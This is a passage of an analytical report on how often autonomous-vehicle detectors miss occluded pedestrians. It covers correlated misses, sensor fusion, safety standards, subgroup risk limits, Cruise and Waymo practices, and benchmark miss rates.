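In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) reject the assumption that a detector's misses are independent when images are frequent and the detector is complex. They argue that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which hardly change from one moment to the next. In one of their street recordings, a detector lost a distant car for three scans, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb lidar pulses. If the tracking software assumes independent misses at a rate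 of 5%, three in a row reduce the estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. When they allowed for persistent misses, the probability was 87.5%.

This change improved tracking only slightly. On ten recordings with 281 vehicles, it raised a standard tracking score from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. That is mildly reassuring about vehicles the software already tracks, but it has little bearing on a pedestrian the detector has never found. Motro and Ghosh themselves say that a tracker cannot fix missed detections and can only help the car handle them correctly.

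Some misses are intermittent. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes detectors that find an object in some images and miss it in others, and uses an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness, to recover the lost vehicles. The method works only for objects that the software has tracked before, and it can prolong a false detection.

SMIRK's results offer a rare test of whether a detector's misses are independent from one image to the next, although the pedestrians were simulated. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.13% of pedestrians per image. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, about 75 times as high.

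The cause of a miss matters greatly because it affects whether the detector will miss again on the next scan. Salay and colleagues give the example of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain may be independent from scan to scan, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface will recur. They say their calculation is valid only for typical cars, since a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. As a pedestrian emerges, more of the body becomes visible, so the miss rate should fall, but the clearest images come last, when there is least room to brake. None of these studies measured how many real, heavily occluded pedestrians a detector misses from first view to the last moment for braking, and the derivation can't be completed without that number.

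### Whether another sensor finds the same people

If the camera software persistently misses someone, radar or lidar might still find them. The benefit depends on how the second sensor performs with the people the first one misses. For two detectors that each miss a share p of people, with a correlation ρ between their misses,

share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss 6.4%. In the example with 20 collisions, adding a second detector of this kind would leave two collisions if the misses were independent and about 13 if they were correlated this strongly, both above the target of one.

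Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of image-recognition networks, even when the networks had different designs and separate training data. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. The researchers also imitated different sensors by giving up to five networks different flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation more effectively, though not enough to give the full benefit of independence. The tests used small academic image collections, so the 0.6 figure can't be applied to a camera and a radar on a street. The results do show that a developer has to measure independence rather than assume it.

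Real sensors have some advantages over such networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distance accurately. The same study warns that some faults defeat this redundancy. A software delay can corrupt the data before the car combines them, and a calibration error can shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* notes that a car which merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of its surroundings may come to depend on all three, so that mud on one lens weakens the whole system.

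A parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor that needs a direct line of sight at once. Radar can sometimes still detect the pedestrian, because its signal may bounce off other cars or off the ground beneath the van. *Occlusion aware sensor fusion for early crossing pedestrian detection* (Pálffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2019) tested this with 83 recordings of people stepping out from behind parked cars and vans. The software combined radar with a stereo camera and kept track of which areas were hidden. Unlike ordinary software, it did not treat a lack of detections in those areas as evidence that nobody was there, and it gave more weight to any radar reflection that came from them.

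The combined system detected pedestrians behind parked cars with 80% confidence 0.3 seconds earlier than the camera alone. A car at 40 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time, which could decide whether it stops short of a walking child. That level of confidence came a quarter to half a second later for pedestrians behind vans than for those behind cars.

This experiment is the best evidence here that a second sensor can help detect people a camera misses. But only three people acted as pedestrians. Every recording also contained a pedestrian, so the experiment can't show how often the system would report someone behind parked cars when nobody was there. Pálffy and colleagues also report confidence averaged over many recordings, which doesn't show how many individuals both sensors missed.

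### Monitors that look for missed pedestrians

A run-time monitor is software that checks the detector while the car is driving. *TRIM* (2026) introduces one for lidar that needs no change to the detector. The monitor records summaries of the activity inside the detector's neural network over several scans and looks for patterns associated with a missed object, now or in the near future. A sequence of scans may reveal a developing failure that a single scan does not.

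*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) uses optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between images, to look for nearby pedestrians whom the detector may have missed. Movement can reveal a person whom the detector misses because of their shape or clothing, so this check is more likely to fail independently of the detector. Neither approach can detect a person from whom the sensor received no signal.

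A monitor's value also depends on how the car responds to a warning. A general alert that the detector may be missing something gives the planner no specific pedestrian to brake for, so the natural response is to slow down. A monitor set to catch nearly every miss may slow the car on many streets where nobody is hidden, while a less sensitive one will fail to flag some of the pedestrians the detector persistently misses. *TRIM* therefore reports the false alarm rate at a range of target detection rates.

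## The view that hidden pedestrians need a limit of their own

A target for the whole vehicle limits how many pedestrians it hits, but not which ones. A car could meet a target of one pedestrian collision in a million miles even if nearly all its collisions were with people stepping out from behind parked vans. Supporters of a subgroup limit want those collisions capped separately. The limit might allow a collision in at most one of every 200 encounters with a pedestrian who is at least 80% hidden when they first come into view. It could also apply to the detector alone, for example by capping the share of these pedestrians it detects too late for the car to brake.

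Engineers, lawyers and ethicists have all supported limits on particular kinds of harm, but for different reasons, which lead to different limits.

### A known weakness is a hazard to reduce

Car makers have long used the ISO 26262 standard for dangerous malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software defect. But a detector that misses a child because only her head is showing may be working as designed. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 to cover dangers of this kind (ISO, 2022).

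ISO describes a chain of events that starts with a performance insufficiency, a limit of the technology that can contribute to dangerous behaviour. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is poor classification, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. For the child between parked cars, the insufficiency is that the detector needs to see more of her body, and the trigger is the bonnet covering it.

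Under ISO 21448, a missed detection is a wrong output from one component, and a hazard exists only if the whole vehicle then behaves dangerously. To that extent, the standard is consistent with judging the vehicle rather than the detector. But developers who follow the standard also search for triggering conditions and judge whether the car's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system or restrict where and how it operates.

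*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the two-part test that the developer must meet. The residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures, must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second condition comes close to a separate limit for one group of road users. A child emerging from behind a parked van is a known scenario, so a low total risk would not be enough if the risk to that child were unreasonable.

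However, the standard leaves the developer a lot of freedom. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, and it sets no numerical limit. An acceptance criterion may be qualitative or quantitative, and the standard's examples include positive risk balance. The result also depends on how broadly the developer describes a scenario. A broad scenario such as "a pedestrian crosses the road" averages hidden pedestrians with visible ones, which a narrower one such as "a child emerges from behind a parked van" avoids.

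UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, puts more weight on total risk than the ISO standards do. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), manufacturers following ISO 26262 tend to reduce the risk from each hazard until it is no longer unreasonable, with no explicit duty to work out the total. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks up. It also leaves the developer to define "safe" in the safety case, so a safety case could apparently conform without any limit for hidden pedestrians.

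UL 4600 adds monitoring of known weaknesses after release. It requires safety performance indicators, measurements that help a developer find and reduce risks once the cars are on the road. A useful indicator here would be the time between a pedestrian's head first showing and the car reporting a person. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine-learning components, including their safety requirements and the data used to train and test them. A developer who wanted a detector limit for heavily occluded pedestrians could set it at the component level.

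*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that a safety case should contain both "global" and "scenario-based" acceptance criteria. The developer would have to define each criterion, show that the car meets it, and keep checking after release. This is probably the most practical version of the engineering argument, because it keeps the overall target and adds limits only for scenarios where the developer has reason to expect problems.

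### Good statistics and negligent driving

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints rather than as reducing total risk. Positive risk balance can be one of the constraints, alongside limits on individual risks and on patterns of harm. A car has to satisfy all of them, so a very good result on one can't make up for failing another.

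Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that driverless cars halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, including 15 pedestrians, the driverless cars would kill 50 people, including 30 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 85 to 20. Koopman and Widen expect some of the people affected to object even though total harm has fallen, and they think a definition of safety should account for that objection.

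Koopman and Widen give another example involving negligence. One manufacturer had to recall a driving automation system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall, people would still see the system as an unreasonable risk, because it automates breaking the law. If the car rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had not detected, the company could be liable for negligent driving. Similarly, twenty years without an accident is no defence for a human driver who drove carelessly on the day of a crash.

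The comparison with hidden pedestrians is imperfect, because nobody deliberately programs a car to miss a child, as somebody did with the rolling stop, and no ordinary traffic rule obliges a driver to spot someone who is 80% hidden. Any negligence would lie in how the car drives where its developer knows the detector is unreliable. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a limit on driving, such as a maximum speed for passing a line of parked vans, more directly than a limit on the miss rate.

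Koopman makes the same point about driving conduct in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, written after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in January 2026. He argues that claims of statistical safety will not win public acceptance. For each crash, he would compare what the car did with what a careful and competent driver would have done, including any caution the surroundings called for before the child was visible.

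Someone who judges by total harm could reply that negligence law decides who pays, not whether a useful fleet should operate. A company could compensate the people it injures and keep preventing many more injuries. Koopman and Widen accept that multiplying probability by severity may be adequate where compensation is a morally acceptable response to the harm, but they consider it too narrow for patterns of harm that society rejects on other grounds. The disagreement is sharpest when the developer already knows about the weakness. Paying for an unforeseen accident is ordinary, but it is much harder to defend budgeting for a predictable number of injured children when a repair or a slower approach is available.

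### Who gains and who bears the risk

A fleet's benefits and its remaining risks may fall on different people. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) criticizes ordinary risk management for treating all lives as equivalent while ignoring who is at risk and who benefits. It borrows questions from Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. He asks, for example, how much the exposed people benefit and how much say they have.

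The passengers and the company benefit from a driverless taxi, and the company decides how fast its cars pass parked vehicles. A child on the pavement has no say in that decision, but she also benefits if the cars are less likely to hit her when she is in plain view. The fairness argument is therefore strongest for the few people who are worse off on balance.

The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility turned this concern into a rule in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The first of its 20 recommendations sets a minimum requirement that the vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving. It adds that no category of road user should end up at greater risk than with conventional driving. A fall in total injuries would therefore not excuse a rise among cyclists, for example. Each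 new model or software update has to satisfy the recommendation, so a developer can't offset a bad update against the good record of its other cars.

Whether this protects hidden pedestrians depends on the categories. The group gives pedestrians, cyclists, motorbike users and vehicle passengers as examples. In the invented city described earlier, total pedestrian injuries fell from 100 a year to 32, while injuries to hidden pedestrians rose from 20 to 24. The fleet passes if pedestrians are one category, and it also passes if children are a category, because their overall risk falls too. It fails only if "hidden pedestrians" is a category, and being hidden is a situation most people are sometimes in rather than a kind of person.

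Hidden pedestrians would also suffer 75% of the remaining injuries, against 20% under human driving. Most of this increase comes from making everyone else safer. If injuries to hidden pedestrians had stayed at 20, their share would still have risen to 71%. A regulator concerned with fairness should therefore compare the risk in hidden encounters with the risk under human driving, rather than look at the share of injuries.

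Bonnefon and colleagues go further in another recommendation, which would let policymakers correct existing inequalities as well as prevent new ones. If a group suffers disproportionate harm for the time it spends on the road, policymakers might require cars to slow down or leave more room around its members. Examples include young children, whose movements are less predictable, and people walking in a large group, who may hide one another from view. This could justify a limit for hidden pedestrians even if a fleet already hit fewer of them than human drivers do.

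The recommendation has three conditions. The group must have a high ratio of harm to exposure, the protection must not raise the total harm to another category above its present level, and the car must be able to detect and respond to the people concerned accurately and reliably. Heavily occluded pedestrians may not meet the third condition, because the car may fail to detect them. But a car can usually detect a parked van, so a rule that it must slow down beside parked vans could meet the condition even though a rule that relies on detecting children could not.

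### Doubts about children at Cruise

The conflict between an overall safety record and a particular weakness became public in 2023 at Cruise, the self-driving division of General Motors. In October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the company's cars. Its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) describes the allegation as a possible lack of appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway. Cruise responded by citing its overall record, saying that its safety record over 5 million miles "continues to outperform comparable human drivers" (Fortune, 2023).

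Internal reports obtained by The Intercept, an American news site, then showed that Cruise knew its cars had problems detecting children and knew how often human drivers had to take control, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The company still kept the cars on the road. In one test drive, the software reportedly recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h). Cruise replied that it estimated a collision with a child might happen once every 300 million miles.

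These reports are evidence of what Cruise knew, but they do not measure how often its detector missed children. The test with the dummy does show why a limit on detection alone would be inadequate. The detector apparently picked up the dummy, so the test would have counted as a pass if only misses were measured.

Cruise's figure of one collision in 300 million miles must have come largely from modelling rather than from counting collisions, because that distance was sixty times the company's reported mileage. It is also a rate per mile, which can be low because the cars seldom meet children. If a child emerged in front of a Cruise car once every 100,000 miles, the figure would mean one failure in 3,000 encounters. If that happened once every 10 million miles, it would mean one failure in 30. A subgroup limit based on encounters would distinguish a car that is good at avoiding children from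 one that rarely drives where they are.

### Too many subgroups, zero failures and delay

Anyone who sets a limit for hidden pedestrians will have to explain why there should be none for people in dark coats, people in the rain, or people in both conditions. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and most would contain too few cases to test. Adding limits also makes it more likely that a car that is good enough will fail one by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the tests are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing all of five tests but only a 0.6% chance of passing all of a hundred.

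Koopman and Widen describe a version of this problem that affects all driverless cars. Much of the danger may come from many hazards that are each very rare. No list of subgroup limits could cover them all, so an overall limit is still necessary.

Choosing a few subgroups on stated grounds is more workable. Hüger (2026) proposes a method for deciding which conditions deserve the most testing when time is limited, in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. He gives each condition a weight that rises with how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the condition is likely to occur, how hard detection is and how much a good average might mislead people. Occlusion by a vehicle received the highest weight, 0.23, ahead of darkness at 0.19 and small or distant pedestrians at 0.15. The weights are Hüger's judgements, not measurements, but a tester who uses the method has to give reasons for singling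 out one group and leaving out another.

Hüger tested the method on 1,000 street images with a small, basic detector. Among 200 images chosen by weight, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in one of the listed conditions, compared with 34% of 200 images chosen at random. The difference is less impressive than it looks because about 63% of all the images showed none of the listed conditions. Misses in those images could not count, so choosing from the remainder was bound to raise the score.

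A more serious problem for hidden pedestrians is that the method relied on the detector's own output to tag images as showing occlusion. A person the detector missed completely could not trigger the tag. Hüger warns that the tags may share the detector's failures. A tester checking a limit for heavily occluded pedestrians would therefore need another way to find them, such as human labels or a second sensor.

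Hüger also recommends reporting how much evidence there is for each condition. Only two of his 1,000 images were tagged as night scenes, far too few to draw any conclusions about darkness. A regulator could treat a subgroup with too little data as untested, rather than as passed or failed.

The objection that a separate limit would ban all driving applies only to a limit of zero. In the earlier example of a child who runs out from two metres beside the car's path, a car with 0.4 seconds of delay could stop in time only at about 6 km/h or less, even with hard braking and no margin. No city would accept that speed beside every parked car. But ISO 21448 requires only the absence of unreasonable risk, and the European group compares each category with conventional driving. A workable limit would allow some rate of collisions. It could also exclude collisions that no reasonable driving would have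 prevented, though a developer who decides which collisions qualify can make the limit as weak as it likes.

The hardest objection to answer is that a subgroup limit would delay deployment, but failing the limit need not keep the whole fleet off the road. Suppose that, in the invented city, three-quarters of injuries to hidden pedestrians and a quarter of injuries to visible ones happen on streets lined with parked vehicles. A company could keep its cars off those streets until it had made the repair. The table compares the choices, assuming that human drivers cover any streets the fleet leaves.

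| Pedestrians injured in a year | In view | Hidden | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fleet on every street | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Fleet kept off parked-up streets | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| No fleet | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The restriction results in 15 more injuries a year than putting the fleet on every street, compared with 68 more if the fleet is kept out altogether. The conflict remains, because the restriction prevents 3 injuries to hidden pedestrians but adds 18 to pedestrians in view. Someone who counts only the total would still put the fleet on every street. A supporter of the limit has to argue that the 15 injuries are worth accepting for fairness or responsibility, or find a restriction that adds fewer injuries, such as letting the cars use those streets at a lower speed.

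### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo uses both overall and case-by-case tests before it releases a new version of its system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria Waymo applies, and rejects the idea that developers must choose between judging a system by the total harm it causes and judging whether it behaves acceptably in single events. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a system is ready for release.

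To assess overall safety, Waymo predicts how many collisions the new version will have per million miles at each level of severity, and compares the result with human driving. The prediction uses both real and simulated collisions and near misses. Several other criteria apply to particular cases. One covers the car's behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Another covers situations with a high potential for injury, including how quickly new ones are still being found.

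Waymo's collision avoidance test is the closest thing to a subgroup limit. Waymo puts its software through conflicts that other road users start, and compares each outcome with that of a simulated human driver, called the reference driver model. The software's score rises when it does better than the model and falls when it does worse. Waymo groups the scenarios and sets a minimum passing score for each group, keeping conflicts with vulnerable road users separate from those between vehicles.

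How much this protects hidden pedestrians depends on how the scenarios are grouped, and the description of the test includes no separate group for them. Suppose a group contains 50 pedestrian scenarios, 10 of them with heavy occlusion. The car does better than the reference driver model in 15 scenarios with a visible pedestrian, worse in 8 with an occluded one, and equally well in the rest. If every scenario counts equally, the group scores plus 7, but the 10 occluded scenarios would score minus 8 as their own group. The choice of reference driver matters as much as the grouping, because a scenario scores zero if the car and the model hit an emerging child equally hard.

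Waymo does not publish its passing scores or other numerical targets in this account. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, and then on minimum values. Until they do, outsiders can see that Waymo has separate passing scores but not whether those scores are demanding.

A low score in one group also doesn't automatically stop a release. Senior staff weigh the twelve criteria together, and none formally takes priority. They can approve a release with conditions, such as fewer miles, a gradual introduction or a different split of driving between cities. But Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has in the past been enough to block an entire deployment.

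## How often detectors miss hidden and small pedestrians, and which misses matter

A regulator setting a limit for heavily occluded pedestrians would first need to know how often today's detectors miss them. Nearly all public figures come from benchmarks, which are collections of street images with pedestrians marked by hand. Researchers run a detector on the images, compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones and publish a score. The best-known scores leave out many of the pedestrians who are hardest to find.

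### Which pedestrians a benchmark counts

CityPersons is one of the most widely used benchmarks for street scenes. To build it, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, labelled about 35,000 people in 5,000 images from 27 cities in and around Germany. For each pedestrian, an annotator drew a line from the top of the head to a point midway between the feet, guessing their positions if something hid them. Software then drew one box around the whole person, with a width of 0.41 times its height, and a tighter box around the visible part. Occlusion follows from the two areas:

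occlusion = 1 − (area of visible box / area of full box)

If only the top quarter of a child shows above a bonnet, across the full width of her bounding box, she is 75% occluded. But boxes can understate occlusion. If a roadside sign hides a man's body but leaves his head and feet in view, the box around his visible parts is almost as large as the box around all of him, so he counts as hardly occluded.

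The headline score covers the "reasonable" subset, which is pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% occluded. A separate score for heavy occlusion has the same minimum height, but researchers disagree about its upper limit. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) counts people who are 35% to 80% hidden, while *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) sets no upper limit. In its comparison of detectors, the survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) uses a special symbol to show which range a result used. EuroCity Persons has a label for people who are more than 80% hidden, but its occlusion score covers only those between 40% and 80%. A child with only the top of her head visible above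 a bonnet may therefore not count towards any of these scores.

CityPersons also has a score for small pedestrians, who are 50 to 75 pixels tall and at most 35% occluded. Feifel and colleagues estimate that a 1.7-metre person 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in these images. At that scale, an adult in the small group is 56 to 84 metres away, and a 1.2-metre child is 39 to 59 metres away. A car at 40 km/h that needs 12.5 metres to stop has time to detect them in later images. The same child 12 metres ahead would be about 245 pixels tall, so the score mainly measures how well a detector finds distant people rather than small people close to the car.

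The headline subset leaves out a large share of the people in the images. Zhang and colleagues sorted the pedestrians in CityPersons by which parts of the body were hidden, and the patterns that roughly match the headline subset covered only 56% of them. People who are almost completely hidden are excluded because annotators have to guess their outlines, and it would be unfair to mark a detector down for disagreeing with a guess. As a result, a detector can miss all of these people without affecting its headline score.

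### How the score is calculated

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the hand-drawn one by more than half, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Because the confidence threshold trades misses against false alarms, a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. The log-average miss rate combines nine settings, from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale:

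score = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

where MR₁ to MR₉ are the miss rates at the nine settings. This is a geometric mean. If a detector misses 40% of pedestrians at the strictest setting and 2.5% at the loosest, and the miss rate falls by the same ratio at each step, the score is 10%. The ordinary average would be 14.5%.

A detector that scores 10% could therefore miss far more or far fewer than one pedestrian in ten when used in a car, because the car would run it at only one setting. Even the strictest of the nine settings allows 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second, so a developer who needed fewer from the detector itself would have to accept more misses.

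### The best scores

Khan and colleagues published one of the strongest full sets of CityPersons scores in 2023. The EuroCity Persons *Detection benchmark*, which no longer accepts entries, lists the final standings for that dataset. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Benchmark and detector | Headline | Small | Heavy occlusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CityPersons validation images, Khan and colleagues, 2023 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 31.9 |
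| The same images, with extra training data, 2023 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 |
| CityPersons test images, Khan and colleagues, 2023 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 24.7 |
| EuroCity Persons by day, leading entry, 2020 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 21.6 |
| EuroCity Persons by night, leading entry, 2020 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 23.1 |

The score for heavy occlusion is between three and a half and five times the headline score in every row. Newer results don't change this much. *Favoring One Among Equals* (Shastry, 2024) reported a CityPersons headline score of 8.3%, slightly better than the 8.5% in the first row. The best entry in Wizwand's *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)*, a list of results gathered from research papers, is 36.9%, dated January 2026. The list is incomplete, since Khan and colleagues had already done better, but it shows no sign of a sudden improvement.

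*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports ordinary miss rates, which are easier to interpret, for a detector tested on KITTI, another set of German street images. The detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones.

Detectors have improved. On the CityPersons test images, where lower scores are better, an early detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 13.0% on the headline subset, 37.2% on small pedestrians and 50.5% on heavily occluded ones. By 2023 Khan and colleagues had cut the score for small pedestrians by almost four-fifths and roughly halved the other two. They also reported the first detector to beat a human baseline, with 0.87% against 0.88% on Caltech, an older American benchmark, but that comparison used only the headline subset. Their best published score on heavily occluded pedestrians in Caltech was 19.5%.

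A good headline score is also a poor guide to performance under occlusion. Two earlier detectors, APD and F2DNet, scored 8.8% and 8.7% on the CityPersons headline subset, where lower is better. Under heavy occlusion, they scored 46.6% and 32.6%.

Most of these scores come from detectors trained on images from the same collection as the test. When Khan and colleagues trained their detector on EuroCity Persons and tested it there, it scored 4.7% on the headline subset and 23.8% on heavily occluded people. When they trained it on CityPersons instead, its scores on the same EuroCity images rose to 17.0% and 49.6%. The scores rose even though both collections show European streets by day, so a company that moves its cars to a new city can't assume a published score will hold there.

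### How detection declines as more of a person is hidden

The benchmarks put people into two or three broad groups, and small size or poor light may cause some of the misses attributed to occlusion. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, tried to isolate the effect of occlusion. They collected 724 images of 820 pedestrians and estimated how much of each person's body surface was hidden. Some obstructions were real, and the researchers added others digitally so that each ten-point band of occlusion, from 0–9% to 90–99%, contained at least 55 people.

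They then ran seven detectors that were popular at the time, all trained on general photographs. The share of people found generally fell sharply once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet began to fail when about 30% was hidden. SSD and SSDlite still found most people when 60% was hidden, but they produced about 100 times as many false alarms as the detectors with the fewest. For one partly hidden person, SSD reported 84 boxes. Only one was correct, and its confidence score was about 20%.

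This decline helps explain why headline scores look so good. They cover only pedestrians who are at most 35% occluded, and for most of the seven detectors the steep decline began above that level. The comparison is approximate because Gilroy and colleagues measured occlusion by body surface, while occlusion in CityPersons is calculated by comparing bounding boxes.

Gilroy and colleagues also checked whether a visible head affects detection, since the head is usually the first part of a child to appear above a bonnet. They tested three of the detectors separately on the 568 people whose heads were visible and the 252 whose heads were hidden. Detection declined with occlusion in both groups, so a visible head did not prevent the decline when more of the body was hidden.

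The seven detectors are now old, and none was trained specifically on street scenes, but later work on detectors trained on CityPersons had similar results. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any body joint significantly raised the miss rate. It gives as a typical case people behind vehicles with only the head and upper body showing. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. Someone who steps out from between parked cars is usually side-on to the approaching car.

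### An average that hides most of its misses

Suppose a set of images contains 10,000 pedestrians. Of these, 9,500 are clear, and a detector misses 2% of them, or 190 people. The other 500 are heavily occluded, and it misses 40% of them, or 200 people. The overall miss rate is

(190 + 200) / 10,000 = 3.9%

which sounds respectable, yet just over half of the misses fall on 5% of the people.

An average like this also gives developers the wrong incentive. Halving the misses among clear pedestrians would remove 95 misses and lower the average to 2.95%. Reducing the miss rate for heavily occluded pedestrians from 40% to 30% would probably be harder, but would remove only 50 misses and lower the average to 3.4%. A team with a target for the average would sensibly work on the clear pedestrians and leave the miss rate for heavily occluded ones at 40%.

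Whether that is a bad choice depends on which misses are dangerous. A clear pedestrian might be 80 metres away on the pavement, or directly in front of the car. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving each pedestrian a weight that reflects the danger of a miss:

weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the detector misses person i and 0 if it finds them, and wᵢ is the weight for that person. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), base the weight on an object's distance, direction and speed relative to the car. Volk and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020), also consider the object's size and the damage a collision could do. The threat-based test by Lyssenko and colleagues, described earlier, is a similar measure.

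### Misses within braking distance

Feifel and colleagues use the simplest kind of weighting, in which each person counts fully or not at all. They sorted 2,549 pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images into five groups, using labels that show which object each pixel belongs to. Three groups contain occluded people: 364 hidden by objects such as cars and signs, 438 hidden by other pedestrians, and 130 hidden by both. The other two contain clearly visible people, with 348 in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. The filtered miss rate is the miss rate within one of these groups.

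Feifel and colleagues use a braking calculation to set the line between foreground and background. A car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs 12 metres to brake, and it travels up to another 4 metres during a processing delay of 0.4 seconds. Adding a 2-metre margin and the 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car gives 22 metres. A 1.7-metre person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the image, so they place every clearly visible person at least 190 pixels tall in the foreground.

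Feifel and colleagues also divided false alarms into three kinds: boxes in the right place but the wrong size, boxes slightly to one side of a real person, and ghost detections, which don't correspond to any pedestrian. They consider ghosts the most disruptive, because a misplaced box at least marks a place where somebody is standing.

To see whether these distinctions matter, they trained 44 detectors, 11 with each of four backbones. A backbone is the part of the network that extracts visual features from the image. The table gives the average scores in per cent, and only ghosts count as false alarms in the last column.

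| Backbone | Headline score | Foreground score |
|---|---:|---:|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 1.9 |

BGC-HRNet-w32 ranks first on both the headline and foreground scores, but the order of the other three is reversed, with MDLA-UP-34 dropping from second to last. The 95% confidence interval for its foreground score is 2.5% to 3.1%, just above CSP-ResNet-50's 1.9% to 2.4% (lower is better). The order of CSP-ResNet-50 and FPN-ResNet-50 could easily be due to chance. Background scores for the four backbones followed the headline order, which suggests that the headline subset mostly measures how well detectors find distant people.

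With the threshold set low enough, 37 of the 44 detectors found everyone in the foreground. The worst foreground miss rate was 0.29%, or one person out of 348. The detectors did well on people in plain view, but only with frequent false detections. Even the best of the 44 could reach its lowest foreground miss rate only with 0.48 false detections per image, or almost five a second at ten images a second.

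### Whether weights can define failures away

Any weighting is risky because a developer can improve the score by giving little or no weight to the pedestrians the detector misses most. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, the same detector has a weighted miss rate of 2% if heavily occluded people have a weight of zero, 3.9% if they count the same as everybody else, and 9.9% if each counts five times as much.

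The foreground score shows how this can happen without bad intent. It covers only people who are clearly visible, so it leaves out all 932 people in the three occluded groups, 37% of the total. A child behind a bonnet ten metres ahead would not count, however dangerous the miss. Feifel and colleagues argue that a realistic test should give priority to people near the car over those who are heavily occluded, but some people are both, and they are the ones at issue. Their method does keep the occluded people in labelled groups, so a tester could easily score them separately.

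The height limit can also put a child in the background when she is within the car's braking distance. A 1.2-metre child reaches 190 pixels only when she is about 15.5 metres away, so the rule treats her as background if she stands in plain view at 20 metres. At 40 km/h, the same formula gives a braking distance of 32 metres, which would lower the limit to about 130 pixels and bring many more people into the foreground.

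A similar problem can arise when the detector helps decide which images are dangerous. Hüger's method for choosing test images scores each image by adding up the weights of the conditions found in it, with occlusion by vehicles weighted most heavily. An image tagged only for small pedestrians scores 0.15, and one also tagged for occlusion and a crowd scores 0.46. The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the 200 highest-scoring images, which should have been the hardest, compared with 95.5% in 200 images chosen at random.

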